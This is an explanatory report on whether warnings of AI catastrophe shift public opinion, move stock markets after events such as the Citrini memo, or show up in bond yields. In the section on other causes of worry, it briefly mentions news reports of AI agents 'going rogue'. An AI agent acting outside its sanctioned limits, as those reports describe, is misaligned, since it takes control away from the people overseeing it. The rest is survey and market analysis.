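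## Does hearing about AI doom change what the public believes?

Reading a few warnings about AI catastrophe makes people slightly more likely to say AI could cause one. It doesn't seem to make them less worried about the harm AI already does. It is much harder to tell whether years of such warnings have changed what the public believes, because pollsters ask about different things and many other events have affected opinions of AI.

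### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose their predictions after seeing the results.

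One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would sound alike.

Participants then rated outcomes in up to three ways. For "capability", they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. For "likelihood", they considered only the next ten years. For "impact", they rated how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

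The existential headlines raised capability ratings for existential harms by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all were false.

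The effect is probably real but small, and the capability question is an awkward measure because someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone and still consider that very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two questions because they realised the capability question might be mixing different judgments. Of the three, the likelihood ratings for existential harms are the closest to a risk estimate, but the article gives no matching estimate of how far the headlines moved them.

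The experiments give little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which would have lowered their ratings of those harms. Capability ratings for present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Likelihood ratings showed no reliable change. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten and narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, rated impact rose by 0.11, and the margin of error makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

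Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential threats. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Part of the reason may be that the scale stops at ten, so a person who gives job losses an eight can rate extinction only two points higher. The impact ratings therefore can't be used as the loss *L* in the smoke-detector rule.

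The participants were paid volunteers from a research website. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the volunteers may be more or less worried than the public as a whole. On this point, the results of a poll with a random sample are consistent with the experiments. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% of US adults saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computers and 65% of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33% for human extinction.

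### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't distract readers from present harms a few minutes later. But their questionnaire asked about present harms by name. Like the on-screen reminder in Enke's experiment, the questions may have reminded participants of what they would otherwise have overlooked. Without such a reminder, someone who reads about extinction may not think about biased software for the rest of the day.

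Many critics are also more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation could move $10 million from research on discrimination to research on extinction even if public opinion stayed the same. Critics would still need to show that warnings of extinction caused the move. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises a similar problem with the claim that fears of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, noting that ChatGPT may have caused both.

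Hoes and Gilardi did not question participants again, so the experiments can't show whether the extra worry lasts. If it fades within a day, it matters little. On the other hand, most participants, including those in the control group, had probably come across warnings about AI before 2024. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the effect of all the warnings a person has heard could be much larger.

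Researchers also cannot convert the ratings into probabilities. A person whose estimate of the chance of extinction rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, might move a third of a point on a ten-point scale, and so might a person whose estimate rises by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. Asking for a percentage would help, although the question's format can change the answer a great deal.

### Concern, probability and priority

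In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked US adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to kill them. The question is about a threat that "could potentially" exist, and a person can reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of everyone dying. Respondents also had to guess whether to rate how bad the outcome would be or how much they worry now, which depends on how likely they think the danger is. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely but sees no point in worrying could truthfully answer "not concerned".

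Questions about likelihood produce much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

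Saying these voters "don't care" may be unfair, because some may think no politician can do anything about the danger and would rather vote on the price of food. But it is hard to believe that so many people put the chance of extinction above 50% and consider it less urgent than two ordinary political issues. Many of the "likely" answers are probably quick reactions to a question the voters had rarely thought about.

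Respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments when they answered the survival question. They would still fear a catastrophe, but not necessarily one caused by humans losing control of AI.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 move opinion?

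In September 2026, Coxon's warning went viral and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. If attention has a large and immediate effect on opinion, polls taken before and after that month should differ.

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked Americans the same question in March and at the end of September. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The larger change came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was up 11 points from April 2025. However, the question concerns daily life, so a person could have begun to fear extinction in September and still given the same answer.

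Polls on the pace of AI show no jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew's respondents could also say they were unsure, and 16% did. Of the rest, 75% said "too quickly", so opinion may even have softened by September, but differences between pollsters' methods could easily account for gaps of this size.

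No pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after the warnings. Jain's 27% in early June and ABC's 33% in October don't establish a rise, because voters in the first poll judged whether extinction was "likely" and adults in the second judged whether the risk was "high". The mismatch is worse between YouGov's survey from early 2026, in which 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac's 73% about six months later. YouGov asked whether some technology *will* end humanity and Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* it, so the two figures don't show that fear nearly doubled.

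Over a longer period, fear of extinction from AI has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the amount of attention alone determined what people fear, both groups should have become more worried, unless conservatives saw far fewer of the warnings.

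Conservatives may instead distrust the people giving the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which participants read that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News.

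General unease about AI is older than the September warnings. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. It left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample.

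The wording changed the size of the gap but not its direction. In Pew's survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Although Roser published the comparison in November, interviewing for four of the five surveys ended before September, so it mostly describes opinion before the warnings.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans "more concerned" about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT and came in the same year as a famous statement in which AI scientists and executives warned of extinction, so the trend can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the warnings. But the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, through three more years of warnings.

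### Jobs, electricity bills and other causes

Even if polls had shown a jump in September, the warnings would have been only one possible cause. Fear for jobs can make people dislike AI even if they have never heard an argument about extinction, and that fear had been growing for at least a year. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% in April 2025. The share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

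In the same March poll, 65% also opposed building a data center in their community, and the most common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard (2026).

The effects of incidents are harder to separate from those of warnings. Quinnipiac's September poll followed reports of AI agents going rogue. Such reports draw attention to the risk but are also evidence about it, so any increase in worry could have been a sensible response.

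Personal experience with AI has not made the public as a whole more positive about it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI to research topics they are curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while opinion of AI worsened. Young adults are among the most negative. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

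That poll also contains a hint that secondhand information matters. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. People can judge AI's effect on themselves from experience, but they must learn about its effect on society mostly from others, including the news. Still, a programmer who saves an hour a day with AI and expects it to put other people out of work would also say it was good for them but not for society, even if nothing they had heard about AI was distorted.

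### Do warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people?

Some campaigners think talking about extinction doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. Few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children performed best.

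They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. If the first is right, many people will avoid doom claims, which would limit how far those claims can distort the public's beliefs.

The message test deserves more weight than the psychological theory. The researchers work for campaign and communications groups that want AI risks reduced, so they had no obvious motive to find that the extinction message fails. Their theory doesn't easily explain the effect of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that reminders of death don't always put people off. The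 huge audience for Coxon's post, ten months after their paper, also shows that many people will at least look at a warning of extinction.

Looking at claims about AI doom or answering a poll about AI doesn't mean that someone will act. In September 2026, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Those figures don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

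They don't show how likely people think extinction is, either. In Engagious's first round of tests, people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign or warning could therefore raise either support for strict rules or people's estimates of the risk without changing the other.

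## Do stock markets react more strongly to bad AI news than to good?

Existing studies don't establish whether share prices react more strongly to bad AI news than to good. Prices have fallen sharply on bad news and risen sharply on good news. The Citrini memo is the best-known doom claim that seemed to move the market, but investors had several other reasons to sell at the time. This evidence all concerns economic disruption, not extinction or loss of control.

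### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) appeared on Sunday, 22 February, written as a memo to investors from June 2028. Citrini labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI causes a crisis because it works extremely well. Companies replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers earn less, like the product manager who goes from $180,000 to $45,000 as an Uber driver, so they spend less. The companies that sell to them then lose revenue and cut more staff, in a loop with "no natural brake".

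The story also names real companies. In it, AI agents that shop for people compare prices across dozens of delivery apps, which ruins DoorDash's business. The agents also avoid card fees of 2–3%, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Software firms lose customers and default on loans from private lenders. Investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market because even borrowers with excellent credit can no longer count on their salaries.

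The memo circulated widely among traders before the market opened on Monday, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%, the S&P 500 1.0% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%. Some of the companies named in the memo fell much more. American Express lost 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2.

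### Other reasons to sell

President Trump had raised a new global tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier tariffs. An Associated Press report on the day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), led with this news and did not mention Citrini.

IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still run on IBM computers. The Dow weights its 30 companies by share price, so IBM's fall of about $34 a share took roughly 200 points off the index, a quarter of its loss that day. Another Anthropic tool, which looks for security flaws in code, had been driving down cybersecurity shares such as CrowdStrike.

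Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) dates the trend to 30 January, when Anthropic released a set of plug-ins for tasks such as sales and marketing. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies that AI might harm. That fall was bigger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before Citrini published. A viral post by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, might have contributed to it. He had published "Something Big Is Happening" on 9 February, and Reuters later counted 85 million views.

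The best evidence that the memo mattered is that shares in American Express and DoorDash fell, because COBOL can't easily explain those losses. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) doesn't mention Citrini either, but it attributes the losses at American Express and Capital One to fears that AI could slow spending by people with high incomes, which is a central idea in the memo. KKR is a less convincing example. Shares in firms like it were already under pressure because another private lender, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

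So the memo probably caused part of the fall in the share prices of some companies it named, and perhaps a small part of the fall in the whole market. Shares in makers of everyday consumer goods rose 1.5% that day and healthcare shares rose 1.2%, so many investors seem to have been moving money into safer companies rather than preparing for the economy to collapse.

### Did investors believe the story?

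The index can fall slightly even if investors think the memo's scenario is unlikely. In the memo, the S&P 500 rises to nearly 8,000 by October 2026 and then loses 38%, which leaves it just under 5,000, about 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If investors otherwise expected the index to hold its value, it should fall 1% when they raise their probability of Citrini's scenario by about 3.6 percentage points, such as from 1% to 4.6%. This calculation ignores dividends and interest, and generously assumes that the memo caused the whole fall.

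The same calculation gives a different answer for American Express. Even if the scenario made the company's shares worthless, the scenario's probability would have to rise by 7.2 percentage points to justify a 7.2% fall. Investors may have overreacted, or they may have thought that AI agents could take business from card companies without causing a depression.

Two days after publication, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). It noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies currently use. If demand raised the price of computing power until AI cost more than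 a worker, companies would keep the worker.

Flight's main objection is about demand. If companies produce more at lower cost, either prices fall, which lets consumers buy more, or profits rise, which owners can spend or invest and governments can tax. Total demand could collapse only if nearly all of these channels failed while AI replaced almost all valuable human labour.

This is a strong argument against the full scenario, but parts of it are less convincing. Stable AI use in early 2026 is only weak evidence against mass layoffs in 2027. Flight also argues that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because national accounts must balance. That is true, but in Citrini's story output does eventually fall, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

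Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agreed that the economics was wrong. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it hurt had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of that. Citrini tries to describe such a problem in its sections on mortgages and private loans, so the disagreement is partly about how fragile those borrowers are.

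Krugman also pointed out that the memo contained no new facts, but a reaction to it could still have been rational. An investor may know that American Express relies on card fees and that AI agents can compare prices, but never have connected the two. Reading a memo that connects them can reasonably change the investor's estimate of what the company is worth.

History also supports some of the underlying worry. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw a similar pattern in early 2026, with profits rising relative to wages. But this precedent supports a forecast of unhappy workers much better than one of falling share prices, because shareholders own the profits.

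### What later prices can reveal

If investors overreact to bad news, the shares they sold should later recover compared with similar shares. If they underreact, the shares should keep falling. If the first reaction was about right, later changes should be unpredictable. This test needs many cases because other news soon affects any single share.

On 24 February the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, regaining nearly three-quarters of its loss, according to Newsday (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *S&P 500 rebounds as Anthropic update tempers AI angst* (2026) reports that, among the named companies, Capital One rallied while American Express and Mastercard fell again. IBM, which had fallen because of COBOL, rose 2.7%, recovering less than a fifth of its loss.

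Even the index's rebound is weak evidence that investors overreacted, because there was also good news on Tuesday. The chipmaker AMD rose 8.8% after agreeing to supply Meta. Anthropic announced new tools developed with partners, which helped software shares recover, according to Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026). Investors may have judged Monday's news correctly and then responded to Tuesday's.

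*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) used an event study to measure *abnormal returns*, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that service old computer systems had an average abnormal return of about −6.4%, so the rebound had not cancelled their losses by the third day. But the sample is very small, and these companies were the most exposed to the COBOL news, so the result can't measure the effect of Citrini's memo.

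By early December the S&P 500 was at about 7,409, according to market prices published with *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026). Anyone who sold the index at the close on 23 February missed a gain of about 8%. That gain doesn't refute Citrini's scenario, because share prices also rise in it until October 2026, by more than they actually did.

### How investors treat good and bad news in general

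The economist Paul Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) measured pessimistic language in a daily Wall Street Journal column about the stock market from 1984 to 1999. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher than usual, the Dow's next-day return was about 0.08 percentage points lower, and most of that loss disappeared within the week. The recovery suggests the column's tone had briefly pushed prices too low. However, Tetlock used a single scale from cheerful to gloomy, so his result doesn't show that gloom moved prices more than cheer did. The 0.08-point drop is also less than a tenth of the S&P 500's fall on 23 February.

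Camelia Kuhnen's *Asymmetric Learning from Financial Information* (2015) tests more directly whether people learn differently from losses than from gains. Participants in its experiment had to work out whether a stock was good or bad. A good stock paid the better of two amounts 70% of the time, and a bad stock did so 30% of the time. In some rounds the amounts were gains of $10 and $2, and in others losses of $2 and $10.

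Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the stock is good should lower that estimate to 30% after seeing the worse amount, whether it is a $2 gain or a $10 loss, because both provide the same information. But participants became too pessimistic when they were losing money. If professional investors behave the same way, a bad story about AI should have more effect after weeks of losses in software shares than during a boom. Professionals who trade against other people's mistakes may be less prone to this than the participants were.

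Bad news may also reach prices sooner than good news. Foster, Lopatnikova and Satchell (2020), in *Asymmetries of Stock Returns and Price Delay*, used US share prices from 1963 to 2019 to test how quickly individual shares respond to moves in the whole market. For each share, they checked whether the market's moves in earlier weeks helped explain the share's return in a given week. Shares caught up with market falls faster than with market rises. Other researchers have found that bad news reaches prices more slowly when rules restrict short-selling, a way to profit from falling prices.

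A faster reaction can look like a stronger one. Suppose good and bad news of equal size should each move a share price by 4%. The price falls 3% in the first week after the bad news and 1% in the second, but rises 2% in each of the two weeks after the good news. A researcher who measures only the first week will conclude that investors react 50% more strongly to bad news. But investors reacted too little to both in that week, and their reaction to the bad news was closer to the correct 4%.

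### Why equal news can have unequal effects

Investors who make no mistakes can still react more strongly to bad news when they already expect things to go well. Imagine a share that will be worth $110 if the AI boom continues and $60 if it ends. Investors give the boom a 90% chance of continuing, so the share costs $105. They then receive a report that is right three times in four.

If the report is good, the chance that the boom continues rises to about 96% and the share gains $3.21. If the report is bad, the chance falls to 75% and the share loses $7.50. The loss is more than twice the gain, although both reports are equally reliable and nobody has overreacted. Good reports are more common when the boom is likely to continue. They arrive 70% of the time in this example, so the smaller gains balance the larger losses.

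If investors initially think the boom has only a 10% chance of continuing, the good report has the larger effect instead. Foster and colleagues discuss such theories and note that the asymmetry should cancel out over a long enough period, so it can't fully explain their result. For AI, the theory predicts large reactions to bad news when share prices are high and large reactions to good news after a slump.

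City AM notes that US shares were very expensive compared with past profits in February 2026, which fits the first half of that prediction. The prediction fits software companies less well, because their shares had already fallen about 20% in less than a month, according to Reuters. Investors in those companies were no longer especially hopeful, so habits like the one Kuhnen found may be more relevant to them.

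### Good news about AI

Share prices have also responded strongly to good news about AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 to identify companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. Over the five days around major releases by leading AI companies, the shares most closely tied to AI use outperformed the least closely tied by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. They also cite an earlier study in which companies whose jobs were highly exposed to AI outperformed less exposed ones by about 5% after the release of ChatGPT.

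These figures are gaps between two groups, so they don't isolate the effect of good news. A gap of 1.7% could mean that the first group rose by 1.7%, or that the second fell by that much because investors expected AI to hurt it. The gaps are also averages, which makes them hard to compare with the 7.2% fall in American Express, a single company on one bad day.

Much of the good news arrived gradually. Across the whole period, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by about 0.6% a week, which would compound to roughly 37% in a year. Excluding the weeks of major releases, the gap was still 0.34% a week. An observer who judged investors' mood only from dramatic days would miss those gains, just as viewers of the German news missed most of the small rises in the DAX. Part of the gap may be a reward for holding riskier shares.

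For individual companies, the reaction to good news can be as large as the falls of 23 February. *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, examined 104 announcements by Chinese companies that were adopting or developing AI. The average abnormal return over the following five trading days was between 4% and 6%, depending on the method. But the median was below 1%, so a few companies with large gains account for most of the average.

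By the twentieth day the average had fallen to between 2% and 4%, while the median had risen slightly. We would expect this if investors had overreacted to a few companies' news and reacted about right, or a little slowly, to the rest. So overreaction isn't limited to bad news. The comparison is imperfect, however, because companies choose when to announce that they are adopting AI but don't choose to appear in a memo about the collapse of their business.

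Investors can also change their minds about whether the same sort of news is good. Anthropic's plug-ins drove software shares down in January, but a second set drove them up on 24 February. The later plug-ins came with partnerships, which suggested that AI would work with existing software instead of replacing it. FactSet, one of the partners, rose 5.9% that day but was still down 30.6% for the year. Layoffs are also hard to classify as good or bad news, because they harm the people who lose their jobs but can raise profits and share prices. A rise in share prices after layoffs therefore doesn't show that AI is good for the economy.

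### The autumn sell-off was about something else

AI shares fell again in the autumn of 2026 because investors worried that AI companies might not earn enough to justify their spending. The economist Marco Annunziata had already said in February that this was investors' real worry, according to *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*. It is nearly the opposite of the fear in Citrini's story, in which AI is so capable that it destroys other businesses.

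Bruce (2026) reports in *Stock market 'corrects'* that the Dow closed at 48,147 on 20 November, about 11% below a high of 54,349. That fall was far larger than the one after Citrini's memo. Bruce describes traders as worried about returns on investment in AI and its data centres.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, shows why such doubts can have a large effect without any frightening story. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson calculated how much revenue the two companies would need in ten years to justify those valuations. Their combined revenue would have to be $2.79 trillion a year if investors want a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, or $733 billion if investors accept 10% and the companies keep 40%.

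In the first case, about three-quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year. Modest changes in investors' assumptions about profits or interest rates can therefore greatly change a sensible price. Neither company's shares traded publicly when investors set these valuations, but the same reasoning applies to listed companies whose value depends on distant profits.

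An investor who sells because AI is disappointing may have become less worried about mass unemployment, and perhaps about extinction. Counting the autumn sell-off as a reaction to doom claims would therefore mistake a possible drop in worry for a rise. Bloomberg also lists earlier AI sell-offs with causes other than doom claims, including cheaper competition from China.

### What a fair test would need

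The hopeful essay published on the same day as Citrini's is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but it reached fewer people. It was also less novel, because investors had spent much of the previous year hearing that AI would bring growth and higher profits. If share prices already reflected that view, even unbiased investors would have had little reason to react to it.

A better test would pair many hopeful scenarios with gloomy ones that independent analysts had rated as equally new, likely and large in their effect on profits. Each scenario would name specific companies, so researchers could compare those companies with similar ones that neither scenario in the pair mentioned. Publishing the scenarios on randomly chosen days would keep other news, such as tariffs or product launches, from systematically distorting the comparison.

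If people share gloomy scenarios more because they are gloomy, comparing gloomy and optimistic scenarios with the same number of readers would remove part of the effect. This comparison would still show whether investors respond more strongly to bad news once they have read it. To measure the total effect, researchers would need to compare posts by authors with equally large followings and let the posts spread naturally.

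Either measurement would require many scenarios. If the average abnormal return of the named companies typically varies by one percentage point for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 63 scenarios of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the 5% significance level. They would also have to follow the shares for months, because a larger first-day reaction to the gloomy scenarios could mean that investors overreacted to them or were slow to respond to the hopeful ones.

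## Can market prices reveal how likely an AI catastrophe is?

Market prices can help rule out that investors expect AI to kill everyone soon, but we can't use them to distinguish a small risk of extinction from a moderate one. Share prices are especially hard to interpret because they depend on both companies' future profits and how much investors value the future. Economists studying investors' beliefs about extinction have therefore mostly looked at interest rates on government bonds.

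### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

People who expect to be dead in 20 years have little reason to save for retirement. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to examine what bond investors expect from AI.

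A simple version of the theory gives the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is impatience (how much less people care about next year than about this year), *δ* is the annual probability of extinction, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Risk aversion, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar's value to people falls as they get richer.

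With 1% impatience, 2% growth, risk aversion of one and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. An annual extinction risk of 1% raises it to 4%. The extra point compensates lenders for the chance that they won't be alive to collect. A lender who is owed $104 next year but has a 1% chance of dying before then will enjoy about $103 on average.

Growth of 3% with no risk of extinction gives an interest rate of 4%, and so does growth of 2.5% with a 0.5% risk. So an economist who sees the rate rise from 3% to 4% can't tell whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

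Fear of economic collapse should lower interest rates, whereas fear of extinction should raise them. People who think they might lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, since assets such as government bonds are very useful in a depression. Those savings would be worthless if everyone were dead, so people who fear extinction have less reason to save.

Chow and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that would greatly speed up growth or threaten human survival. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either investors thought such AI was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. They later found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, as the theory predicts. But this supports only the part of the theory about growth, since there is no record of countries facing different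 risks of extinction.

The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings products that don't exist yet, such as new drugs, people may want to save money to buy them, so rates needn't rise.

Rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to abundance or extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a future in which AI takes over workers' jobs and each household's share of the proceeds depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for wealth beforehand raises interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

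### What happened to bonds when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how bond yields changed around the release of major AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it now and holds it until the government repays it, so yields fall when bond prices rise. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

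US government bond yields fell around these releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information had leaked, since some outside experts had early access to the models. But the early fall could also mean that something other than the releases was moving yields.

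They used several tests to check whether the pattern could be a coincidence. In one, they placed the same number of imaginary releases on random trading days within each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. For the six weeks centred on a release, chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. For the 12-week period in their main analysis, the figure was 13%.

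Another test kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the first test, it doesn't assume that companies release models at random times, which would be wrong if one company rushes out a model in response to another's. The figures were 8% for six weeks and 15% for 12 weeks, though this test had to leave out the most recent releases. So the evidence that yields fell is fairly good for six weeks but weak for 12.

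The evidence is stronger for releases that suggested AI was progressing faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi identified these using Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users predict when "general artificial intelligence" will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17. The test with imaginary releases suggests that chance would produce that fall less than 1% of the time over six weeks and 4% of the time over 12 weeks.

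Releases that moved the forecast earlier by a larger amount tended to come with larger falls in yields over six weeks. The correlation for ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 0.61, but it dropped to 0.22 over 12 weeks. The results were similar when the researchers left out any single release date, including one in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

### Why would faster AI progress lower yields?

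According to the formula, yields should rise if investors come to expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. If the formula is right, investors who saw AI progressing faster than expected must have concluded that growth would be slower or that an extreme outcome was less likely. For Andrews and Farboodi, an extreme outcome means an existential disaster or a post-scarcity society in which everyone has all they want.

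Assuming risk aversion of two, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by an estimated 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by an estimated 0.098 percentage points.

These estimates are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher. The model applies this chance only to years more than a decade away, but over 20 such years it would come to about 45%. Bond investors probably didn't believe in 2022 that an extreme outcome was almost as likely as not, then steadily lower that estimate as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

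One of their results is that long-term ordinary government bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones around the AI releases. Changing beliefs about extreme outcomes can't explain this. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless if everyone were dead by then. If they cost $40 and $60, and investors raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by that date from zero to 10%, the prices should fall to $36 and $54. The ordinary bond would still cost two-thirds as much as the other. The relative price may have changed because investors lowered their forecasts of inflation.

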